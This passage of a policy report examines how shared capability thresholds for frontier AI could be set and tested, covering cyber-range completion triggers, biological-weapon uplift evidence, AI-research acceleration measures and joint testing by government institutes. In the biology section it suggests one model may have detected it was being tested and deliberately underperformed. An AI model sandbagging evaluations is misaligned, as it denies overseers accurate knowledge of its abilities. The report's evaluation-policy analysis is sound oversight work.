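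Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a limit of $1 billion, taken from California's SB 53. To stay below it, a provider would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of the level under public access, which means preventing about $985 of every $1,000 of harm that public access would add. A limit of $500 million would require reducing exposure to about 0.74%.

The $1 billion figure is a questionable limit here because SB 53 applies it to a single incident, whereas the model adds up a year of crimes worldwide, most of them small. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference. The limit is also very strict, at 0.2% of the assumed baseline. Nobody could observe an increase that small when estimates of the baseline range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

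### What the guesses can support

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of the numbers in the model are guesses. They chose the ten pathway figures to add up to the $500 billion baseline, which comes from published research that combined surveys of crime victims with spending on cyber defence. They also chose the number of extra attempts and every exposure multiplier. The 60% success rate comes from a test on an undefended network, but the model applies it to real companies.

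They also estimated that success rate a second way, by multiplying the probabilities of each stage of an attack, from breaking in to collecting the money. This gave 8.4%, about a seventh of the figure they used. They do not reconcile the two estimates. Substituting 8.4% would reduce the total to about $52.4 billion and raise the permitted exposure to about 1.9%.

Despite much of this uncertainty, the estimated harm from public access to a model like Mythos Preview stays above the $1 billion reference. Even with a baseline of $100 billion, the added harm is $13.6 billion. The estimate also leaves out AI's benefits for defenders, but if better defences cancelled all the added harm from less skilled attackers, about $18.25 billion would remain. The added harm falls below $1 billion, to about $0.55 billion, only if the lowest baseline and the 8.4% success rate are combined with defences that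 fully offset the harm from less skilled attackers. Anterola and colleagues don't test their guesses about extra attempts in the same way, but with the lowest baseline, those guesses would have to be about 14 times too high to change the result.

The conclusion about vetted customers is much weaker, because their added harm of $0.32 billion would also exceed the limit if the exposure multipliers were slightly more than three times too low. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the 1.5% figure as a target for auditors rather than as evidence that any existing programme meets it. Auditors would need to know how often false identities pass the checks, how often users get around refusals and monitoring, and how easily criminals can steal accounts or the model itself.

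The harm model is also of little help in setting a capability threshold. If an AI model never completed AISI's range and the other guesses stayed the same, the added harm under public access would still be $49.9 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from crimes such as phishing and email fraud, which don't require the ability to take over a company network. By this measure, an AI model could exceed the limit 50 times over before it ever completed the range. Anterola and colleagues accept that their trigger does not depend on the dollar figures. The figures are more useful for comparing release conditions than for deciding when safeguards should begin.

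### A trigger at the first completion

Anterola and colleagues propose a series of cyber thresholds and define the lowest most precisely. A model reaches it by fully completing The Last Ones at least once within 100 million tokens, using the same supporting software as every other model. The tester must fix the number of attempts in advance. If a model reaches this threshold, its provider must add safeguards but does not have to withhold the model.

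They chose zero as the dividing line because no model had completed the range before 2026, and because a yes-or-no result is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%. An outsider with access to the range could check the result. Kestrel, the invented model from the earlier examples, succeeded four times in ten with its safeguards off and once with them on, so it would reach the trigger either way. The testers could therefore reach a verdict without first agreeing on which version the threshold covers. Company B would have to add safeguards even though it set its own tier at nine successes in ten.

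The trigger is more lenient than OpenAI's own practice, because OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, two months before the first reported completion. A common minimum allows companies to be stricter, but the trigger would mainly constrain companies other than OpenAI.

Anterola and colleagues added a statistical condition because they did not want one lucky attempt to decide the verdict. They calculate an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. A model reaches the trigger only if the lower end of that interval is above zero.

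This condition changes nothing, because a model that has succeeded once must have a success rate above zero. After one success in ten attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.25% to 44.5%, so its lower end is above zero. After no successes, the lower end is exactly zero. The same is true for any number of attempts, so the rule still depends only on whether the model succeeds at least once.

Repeated failure is harder to interpret. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 95% chance of failing each attempt. Its chance of failing ten in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so it would usually escape the trigger. More attempts make this less likely:

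| True success rate | No success in 10 attempts | No success in 30 | No success in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 5% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | Almost never |

Ten failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 31%, at the same level of confidence. Anterola and colleagues still list success rates below 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models that never completed the range. The evidence for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex is even weaker. Anterola and colleagues count 15 failures for one and ten for the other, but AISI ran only five attempts on each with up to 100 million tokens.

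The number of attempts therefore determines how strict the rule is, but the proposal does not specify it. If each company could choose its own number, a company that wanted to avoid the trigger would have a reason to test as little as possible. The AI Office and AISI would need to agree on the number as well as the range. They would also have to decide how to count repeated rounds of testing, since a company could otherwise report only the round with the fewest successes.

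A stricter rule could require the lower end of the interval to exceed 5%, which would take three successes in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 would meet this rule on AISI's count but not on either of the others, so the discrepancy would affect the result, although it made no difference at the lowest trigger. A model with a true success rate of 20% would also fall short about 68% of the time with ten attempts. With 60 attempts, the same rule would require eight successes, and such a model would reach that number about 93% of the time. However, 60 attempts could use up to six billion tokens for a single version of a model.

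The simple rule, with about 60 attempts, seems better for a trigger that leads only to extra safeguards. Missing a dangerous model would probably do more harm than adding safeguards to one that succeeds rarely. The stricter rule would suit a decision to restrict or withdraw a model, because the provider could reasonably object to losing its market over a single successful run.

For now, nobody has the power to enforce the trigger across companies. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 penalises a company only for breaking its own framework, and they suggest that a mechanism such as the EU's Code could make wider enforcement possible. A signatory to the Code could already adopt the trigger voluntarily as one of its own tiers under Measure 4.1.

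### After GPT-6 Astra

The strongest models had already passed the proposal's lowest trigger when it appeared, since GPT-5.5 and both versions of Mythos Preview had completed the range. Anterola and colleagues say the range can still distinguish between models, citing a maximum of 22 out of 32 steps. But 22 is an average, and the later version of Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in six of its attempts. AISI had warned in April that undefended ranges would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models.

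In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the higher Critical level of capability. On 1 September, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at that level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the test material might have been in Astra's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

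Experts also used Astra to attack a well-defended browser and operating system. For the browser, it built a complete attack that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. These results fit the first route to Critical fairly well, although the definition refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI described only a few in detail.

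OpenAI released Astra on 3 September even though it had reached Critical, after delaying parts of its development and strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. The company planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, then extend access to more defenders.

OpenAI's safeguard figures help show how demanding the 1.5% target is. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusals were the only protection and real misuse resembled the test, the remaining 8.5% would be more than five times the target. To meet the target, OpenAI's other safeguards would have to stop about five in six of those remaining requests. Real attackers can also keep trying,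 and Astra is presumably more dangerous than Mythos Preview, the model for which Anterola and colleagues calculated the target. The comparison is rough because a refusal rate doesn't measure exposure, but it suggests that training a model to refuse would not be enough alone.

The lowest trigger now does little to distinguish between the most capable models. If Astra completed the range, as seems very likely, the trigger would put it in the same category as GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI judged that Astra could attack well-defended systems at a Critical level and GPT-5.5 could not. The trigger would therefore not help an authority decide whether Astra needed more protection than GPT-5.5.

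The test can still show which providers are approaching the level that the leaders reached in April 2026. A smaller company might have little experience of cyber safeguards when its model first completes the range, and the trigger would mark the point at which to add them. The test would matter most for models with downloadable weights. Under Anterola and colleagues' assumptions, such a release has twice the exposure of a public API, and it cannot be undone. The first completion by a downloadable model could therefore be more serious than the first by GPT-5.5.

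Distinguishing between the most capable models would require a higher shared threshold, but Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold. Anterola and colleagues conclude that harmonisation at that level is not currently possible. They suggest two higher thresholds, one for finding and exploiting flaws and another for attacking well-defended networks, but give no numbers for either. One candidate test for the first contains 1,507 tasks based on real flaws, of which the best models solved about 20%. OpenAI's assessment of Astra would be hard to reuse because it relied partly on an internal test and partly on the judgement of experts working with the model.

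Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, might be an adequate test for a while. The later version of Mythos Preview completed it three times in ten, whereas GPT-5.5 failed to complete it before release. But it has no defenders either. AISI is developing harder ranges with active defences, including monitoring, protective software on individual machines and real-time response to attacks. A first completion of one of these ranges would come much closer to what OpenAI means by Critical. Before any model passes, AISI and the AI Office could agree on the token limit and the number of attempts.

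## Thresholds for biological weapons and for automated AI research

Testers can watch a model complete or fail a practice cyber attack, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, and automated AI research has no single attack to simulate. Anterola and colleagues propose a numerical threshold for automated AI research but not for biological weapons, even though the companies' biological thresholds are similarly worded and their definitions for AI research differ much more.

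### The companies' biology thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower and an upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind has a single threshold for CBRN weapons. The table paraphrases Anthropic's July 2026 wording and the other two companies' 2025 wording.

| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to produce and use weapons with catastrophic potential | CB-2: can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new weapons with catastrophic potential |
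| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |

The lower thresholds all describe a model that helps someone without specialist training or great resources to cause a catastrophe. But the companies compare that help with different baselines. OpenAI counts any help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Anthropic gives no date for CB-1, but for CB-2 it suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. Help that AI models first offered between 2021 and 2023 would therefore count towards OpenAI's thresholds but not CB-2.

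The companies have also reached different conclusions about their models. Anthropic has treated its leading models as having CB-1 abilities since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in 2025 despite having no "definitive evidence" that it met that threshold. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. Gemini may have been less capable in biology, but the threshold wording is too loose for an outsider to tell.

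Anthropic and OpenAI both acted as a precaution. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models could give novices meaningful help, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). If Kestrel's biology results were ambiguous, a company would add safeguards if it had to rule out the danger, but not if it waited for proof. Shared wording would remove this difference only if it specified who has to prove what.

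The two companies' thresholds have fairly similar consequences. OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and for a Critical model it requires safeguards during development. At CB-1, Anthropic filters out dangerous requests, controls which trusted users can bypass the filters, and protects the model against theft.

### Anthropic's doubts about its own wording

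Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quote, that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes CB-1. CB-2 was harder to apply. At the time, it covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams produce weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that, at face value, many models already gave significant help with new weapons, but it considered this reading too literal and judged that Opus 4.7 had not reached CB-2.

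In May, Anthropic rewrote CB-2. The threshold is now met if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This is harder to meet than the earlier requirement of "significant" help, but the rewrite also made the threshold easier to reach by lowering the required harm from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a comparable level.

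In June, under the new wording, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the April wording, this second finding would have come close to an admission that Mythos 5 had reached the threshold, provided the weapons were destructive enough. The new wording probably describes the danger better, but an outsider comparing the April and June verdicts needs to know that the definition changed between them.

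Anthropic later concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 either. MCNAIR, which independently reviewed the public evidence, noted that Anthropic relied on tests that need a lot of human labour. An authority would struggle to repeat these tests for every release. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May.

The July version of the policy left the wording of CB-1 unchanged. If the AI Office and AISI adopted CB-1 as a shared threshold, they would be using a definition that the company that wrote it finds hard to apply.

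### Why Anterola and colleagues propose no number

Anterola and colleagues use the same expected-harm formula for biology as for cyber attacks, but count harm in casualties. They divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the probabilities of success at each stage. Chatbots mainly help with information, but several stages depend on materials and practical skills.

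Suppose an attack had only two stages, with a 50% chance of success in planning and a 1% chance in the practical work. The overall chance of success would be 0.5%. If a model made planning certain to succeed, the overall chance would double to 1%. The model could then raise it further only by helping with the practical work. Anterola and colleagues therefore want a threshold to depend on help with the practical stages.

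The practical stages may protect society less than this calculation implies. An attacker with several ways to complete a stage needs only one to work, so treating the stage as a single hurdle understates the risk. Laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design could also make practical work easier. Anterola and colleagues describe the protection as a "monitored, time-limited assumption".

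Setting a threshold would require evidence that does not yet exist. Anterola and colleagues looked for a biology test that could do what AISI's practice network does for cyber attacks. It would have to cover the whole chain, have validation from several organisations and leave room for better models to score higher. None of the existing evidence meets all three conditions:

| Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
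|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | Leading models score near the maximum | No longer separates one strong model from another |
| Virology Capabilities Test, on practical knowledge | Best models score about 52%, experts about 22% | Covers only part of the chain |
| Anthropic's trials with people | Protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Opus 4.5 | Small samples, no confidence intervals, and outsiders cannot repeat them |
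| RAND's 2024 exercise | No significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI | Scored whole plans, not separate stages |

Anthropic had set a ratio of two as its warning sign before the trials, so Opus 4.5 fell just short of it. The company then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The difference may have been due to chance, or Opus 4.6 may have detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability.

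The other missing evidence is a set of expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage, measured against an agreed baseline. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on this for the AI Act. Even good estimates would remain judgements, because there are almost no sophisticated modern biological attacks to check them against. Cyber experts, by contrast, can eventually compare their estimates of ransomware's success rate with real incidents.

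Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future threshold. Experts would give a range for a model's effect at each stage of an attack, and a computer would simulate many combinations. A model would reach the threshold if, at the 90th percentile of the simulations, it multiplied the chance of a successful attack by more than a set ratio, such as two. The increase would have to come mainly from the practical stages.

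Read literally, this rule would apply when just over one simulation in ten exceeded the ratio. The less certain the experts were, the more easily a model would reach the threshold. That suits a precautionary rule, but a provider could object that it had to add safeguards because of the experts' uncertainty rather than its model's ability.

Another difficulty is that the companies wrote their thresholds with mass-casualty attacks in mind, so a shared threshold based on their wording could miss smaller attacks that California's SB 53 covers.

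### A trial with 153 novices

A randomised trial published in February 2026 offers some direct evidence about novices. Some of its 153 participants had access to AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. If the groups were nearly equal in size, that is four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

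The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make laboratory work easy for novices. More than nine in ten participants failed with or without AI, as one would expect if practical skill is a major barrier. The trial also suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may have been stricter in 2025 than the danger required, although they could not have known this when they released their models.

The trial's result is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. With only about nine successes, it is compatible with AI users succeeding anywhere from about a fifth as often as the other participants to nearly three times as often. If AI had doubled a success rate of 6.6%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 640 participants, more than four times as many as the trial had.

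The trial tested novices in a laboratory, so it does not show whether a model would replace a specialist in an expert team, which is the question for the CB-2 threshold. It also did not cover the parts of an attack that happen outside the laboratory. Companies had released newer models by the time the results appeared, so an authority that waited for a similar trial before every release would always be judging the previous generation.

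### How the companies define faster AI research

OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their thresholds for automated AI research, which the Code treats as part of loss of control, on how much AI speeds up AI progress. OpenAI's threshold is met when AI produces a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and the company can sustain this pace for several months. Google DeepMind's is met when the use of a model causes AI progress to accelerate "substantially" from historical rates, but it does not specify a figure.

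Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", which means as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise expect in two. Automation must plausibly account for much of that acceleration and seem likely to cause even more.

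Doubling the rate of AI progress means achieving two years of progress in one. If AI developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, effective computing power grows ninefold a year. Doubling that rate of progress would require 81-fold growth in a year, not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

Anthropic introduced the acceleration test in February 2026 and has revised it twice since. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the test referred to the pace of AI progress rather than researchers' productivity. In July it decided that steady or slowing progress would not meet the test, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

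So far, Anthropic has found that none of its models has reached the threshold. It concluded that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and had not caused a dramatic acceleration. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) relied on a comparison with Mythos 5, which scored higher on every automated test. That is reasonable, but a mistake about Mythos 5 would carry over to Sonnet 5.

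Tests based on research tasks are becoming less useful for such judgements. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best tests had reached their limit by August, although the company still rated the risk from automated research as low.

### Five times the trend for three months

Anterola and colleagues avoid tests of research tasks and measure the results of research instead. Their method has three steps:

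1. Measure AI progress. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. It remains useful as long as some of those benchmarks are still difficult.
2. Fix a baseline trend. They fit a line to a company's scores over a fixed period, such as 2024 or 2018 to 2024. The slope, r₀, is the normal number of points gained per year.
3. Decide whether a new model breaks the trend. They calculate the rate of improvement since an earlier model from the same company:

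r = (new score − earlier score) ÷ (new date − earlier date)

The company reaches the threshold if r is at least five times r₀ and the two models are at least three months apart. If a company releases models more often than every three months, the comparison uses an earlier model.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's definition, with "several months" read as three. Anterola and colleagues argue that the same factor also fits Anthropic's definition. A company that progresses at twice the normal rate for a year gains an extra year of progress. At five times the normal rate, it gains four extra months of progress every month, so it gains the same extra year in three months.

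They tested the method on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index:

| Model | Score | Days since the earlier model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 122 | Start of baseline |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 138 | 357 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 145 | Start of comparison |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 161 | 134 |

The baseline is 16 points in 357 days, or about 16.4 a year. Mythos Preview gained 16 points in 134 days, or about 43.6 a year. That is 2.66 times the baseline, well below the threshold of five. Opus 4.6 came between the two later models, but only 61 days before Mythos Preview, and using it for the comparison would give a ratio of 3.29. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach the threshold. The scores come from a chart and are slightly imprecise, but the error is far too small to change the result.

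The example also shows how lenient the threshold is. In those 134 days, Anthropic gained about seven months of extra progress, more than half of what its own acceleration test requires. At the same rate for a year, it would have met that test's speed requirement without reaching five times the trend. A company that progressed at four times the normal rate for two years would gain six extra years of progress and stay below the threshold. A company can therefore meet one definition but not the other, even when both require the same extra progress.

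The AI Office and AISI could instead count the extra progress directly and set the threshold at one extra year's worth within any 12 months. This would cover both a company that doubles its pace for a year and one that moves five times as fast for three months. But it would be stricter than OpenAI's definition, so the two bodies could not present it as a minimum that all three companies had already accepted.

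### A baseline that speeds up

Suppose a company's rate of progress doubles every year, from 10 points to 20, 40 and then 80. If an authority always used the previous year as its baseline, the ratio would stay at two, even though progress had become eight times as fast. Anterola and colleagues therefore use a fixed period as the baseline. If that period were the first year, the company would reach the threshold in the fourth.

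The choice of baseline period can still determine whether a model crosses the threshold. If progress was already faster in 2024 than in earlier years, a baseline from 2024 makes the threshold harder to reach. Mythos Preview would have crossed it with a baseline below about 8.7 points a year, roughly half the figure that Anterola and colleagues used. The AI Office and AISI would have to agree on the period before seeing the next model's score, or a provider could reasonably suspect them of choosing it to get a particular result.

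Anthropic instead compares progress with the fastest rate it has observed being sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. This prevents AI's contribution from raising the baseline, but someone has to decide when that contribution became significant.

Anthropic's July revision creates another gap. Suppose a shortage of computing power would slow progress without AI from 16 points a year to eight, but research done by AI makes up the other eight. AI would be doubling the rate of progress, yet the observed rate would stay at 16, so neither Anthropic's acceleration test nor the threshold of five times the trend would apply. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue. The rate could also jump as soon as the shortage ended, and by then the company would depend on AI for half its progress.

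### Progress that no single model caused

The formula assigns a rate of improvement to each new model, but earlier models, staff and computing power produced that improvement. Suppose Kestrel's provider releases a much stronger successor after using Kestrel and two internal models for research, hiring hundreds of people and doubling its computing power. The successor's score would show that progress had accelerated, but not how much of the acceleration Kestrel caused.

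Anterola and colleagues suggest looking for a matching jump in tests of AI research ability, or for a sudden increase in computing power that would explain the acceleration. They also argue that the cause may not matter much. If new abilities arrive five times as fast, defenders have less time to prepare for cyber attacks or biological threats, whether the speed comes from automation or from new data centres.

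This is a good reason to respond to acceleration of any kind, but it makes the threshold awkward to use under the Code. Measure 4.1 requires tiers based on a model's capabilities, and a company's rate of progress is not a capability of any one model. The rate could supplement a capability tier but probably not replace one. Anthropic's test of whether its models could replace its researchers would fit the requirement better, if someone found a reliable way to measure that.

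The choice of safeguards should also depend on what caused the acceleration. If automation caused it, the relevant safeguards would be limiting and monitoring the models that do the research, including any that the company never releases, because restricting customers' access to the successor would do little about research inside the company.

### What an outside body could check

AISI could run the benchmarks on any model it had access to, but it would also need to know when the model was ready, which can be earlier than the public release date. A company that gained 21 points in three months would just cross the threshold under the baseline above, but if it waited another three months to release the model, its apparent rate would halve. Companies also have unreleased models. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic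 had developed one more capable than Mythos 5.

Explaining an acceleration requires even more internal data, such as staff numbers, computing power and the share of research that AI performs. Companies can choose to share such information. METR received non-public material when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed a very low catastrophic risk through automated research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion, which does not mean that METR thought the risk was high. METR (2026) later published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

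The review shows that outsiders can assess such an argument when they have access, but they cannot count on getting it. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a risk report covers a model that has reached the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. The company decides whether a model has reached the threshold, so outsiders have no guaranteed chance to challenge a finding that it has not. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight of the company, can also request a review, but it did not do so for the August report, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*.

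OpenAI's practice has a similar weakness. According to the critical essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an external evaluator. The AI Office could use its legal powers to seek the missing data, while AISI could only request it. To check the rate of progress, the Office would need scores and completion dates for internal as well as released models.

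### A required argument with named evidence

Where no numerical threshold can be justified, a regulator can require a company to argue that a risk is low, and can specify what evidence the company must use. Engineers call such a structured argument a safety case, as Stelling and colleagues explain. A safety case for an AI model might show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

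Anthropic recommends "strong arguments" for the whole industry because it cannot say in advance which tests will be conclusive. It acknowledges that companies may disagree about what makes an argument strong, so it wants third parties to judge the arguments and countries to harmonise their standards of evidence.

For biology, a shared definition could treat a model as dangerous unless its provider shows that it would not significantly help a person with basic scientific training to produce and use a known weapon. The provider's argument would have to include:

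1. results on agreed tests of practical knowledge, with safeguards off and thorough elicitation;
2. a controlled comparison of people working with and without AI, including the sample size and confidence interval, and reasons why the result still applies if the model is newer;
3. expert estimates of the model's effect at each stage, measured against a stated baseline year;
4. a record of how well the safeguards worked, including any period when they failed.

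The last item matters because a provider can recognise a danger and still fail to contain it. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, the company had found an eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters and revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

Under this definition, the February trial would be relevant evidence for a mid-2025 model. The provider of a 2026 model could cite it, but would have to explain why a much newer model would not help novices more than the older models did. Few providers could make that argument from the trial alone.

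For AI research, the regulator could combine a numerical threshold with an explanation from the provider. Progress at five times a fixed baseline for three months would automatically require safeguards. At twice the baseline, the provider would have to explain the cause, using its internal completion dates, computing power, staff numbers and records of AI's contribution to the work. Mythos Preview, at 2.66 times the baseline, would have required an explanation but no automatic safeguards.

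A required argument takes longer to assess than a test score, and two competent reviewers may disagree about it. The definition must therefore specify what happens if the argument fails. For biology, the simplest rule is that the provider must treat the model as having reached the threshold until it produces a better argument.

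## Test results that both bodies could accept

A threshold such as three successes in ten attempts is only meaningful if testers agree on how to run the attempts. In autumn 2024, American, British and Singaporean government institutes ran the same public tests on the same model, Llama 3.1 405B. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that on a reading test with some unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 out of 100 when the British team ran it, 77.5 when the Singaporean team did and 82.7 when the American team did. If an authority had set a threshold of 80, the model would have reached it only in the American test.

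The British and American teams reported margins of error of less than half a point, yet their scores differed by 9.4 points. The margins accounted for random variation within each team's method but not for the choice of method.

The teams also got different scores on a set of school maths problems: 89.9% for Singapore, 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. They compared code and logs, and found that their software differed in how it extracted the model's answers and how long it allowed those answers to be. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

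Sharing code closed most of the gap in maths because that gap came from technical faults. The gap in reading came from deliberate choices. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. To get the same result, the three teams would have had to agree on how much effort to put into instructing the model.

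### What the Code requires of a test

Appendix 3 of the Code covers both problems. It requires model evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy divides into three qualities:

1. Internal validity. The results are as accurate as possible within the test setting and free from flaws in method. Evidence for this includes large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, a close reading of what the model did, and steps to keep the test questions out of its training data.
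2. External validity. The results are a reasonable guide to how the model would behave outside the test. A provider can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.
3. Reproducibility. Other researchers get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A provider can have third parties repeat the test, or securely give the AI Office what it would need to do so.

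A test can be strong on one of these and weak on another. For example, anyone with access can easily rerun AISI's 32-step cyber range, but it has no defenders, which weakens its external validity.

The Code defines elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's performance, so that testers can measure the full range of what it could probably do. Providers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques, such as giving the model more computing power, better tools, improved instructions or extra training. Testers must at least match the skill of people who might misuse the model, and must give it the kind of tools it would have in expected use. By this standard, the British and Singaporean reading scores would have been too low, because the American team showed that better instructions could bring out more ability.

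The requirement to match the skill of likely misusers leaves providers some freedom, because each provider writes its own scenarios of how harm could occur. A company whose cyber scenarios included only amateur criminals would have to match less skill than one whose scenarios included a hostile state. The general duty to use state-of-the-art techniques limits this freedom, but companies can disagree about which techniques qualify.

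Appendix 3 also requires that testers have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need relevant information about the model, such as its system prompt and earlier test results, and enough staff and computing power. Under the Code, 20 business days of testing is enough for most risks and methods. If Kestrel's release date were 5 April, its provider would have to hand over a near-final version in early March, and sooner if it wanted time to act on the results.

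The Code does not specify how many attempts testers should make, how many tokens they should allow, how large a sample they need or how they should count successes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies' practices with Appendix 3.2, mentions CBRN results in which a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Such a score can be much higher than the average success rate over the same five attempts.

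### Joint tests by the AI Office and AISI

The AI Office and AISI already test models together through an international network, which also organised the 2024 exercise. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the name used in the Code. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members confirmed the new name and mandate after meeting in San Diego in December 2025.

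The network's second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and the EU took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

The third exercise, published in July 2025, is the most relevant because the AI Office did some of the testing itself. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes the Office as one of three members that ran the cyber tests. The other two were AISI, which led this part of the exercise, and Australia.

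In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the three teams gave two openly available models, E and F, hacking puzzles from two public collections, Intercode (79 tasks) and the harder Cybench (40 tasks). They started from a common setup of ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then varied different settings while keeping the rest the same. The exercise therefore measured how much each setting affected the results, rather than how far the teams' scores differed.

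| What the teams changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Token limit, from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost none |
| Temperature (how random the model's output is) | Model E did worse at high settings; Model F changed little |
| Instructions to the model | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the model's tools | No significant effect, but the models used far more tokens |
| Choice of puzzle collection | The largest effect |

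With standard instructions, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but 10.5% on Cybench. Two authorities that both set a threshold of 50% on hacking puzzles would therefore reach opposite verdicts if one used Intercode and the other used Cybench.

The other settings mattered less than the teams had expected, which is encouraging for shared tests, but this may not hold for stronger models. Models E and F stopped benefiting from extra tokens before one million, whereas recent models on AISI's cyber range were still improving at 100 million. A shared rule on tokens would therefore work better as a procedure than as a fixed number. For example, testers could raise the limit until results stopped improving, and report if they ran out of money first.

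Testers also need a rule for how many attempts to run and how to count them. Seah and colleagues found that going from five attempts to ten did little to reduce uncertainty about average success. But Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts and failed them in others. A tester would count all 45 as successes if one successful attempt were enough, but would give only partial credit if averaging the attempts. Counting any success suits a threshold that a single success can trigger.

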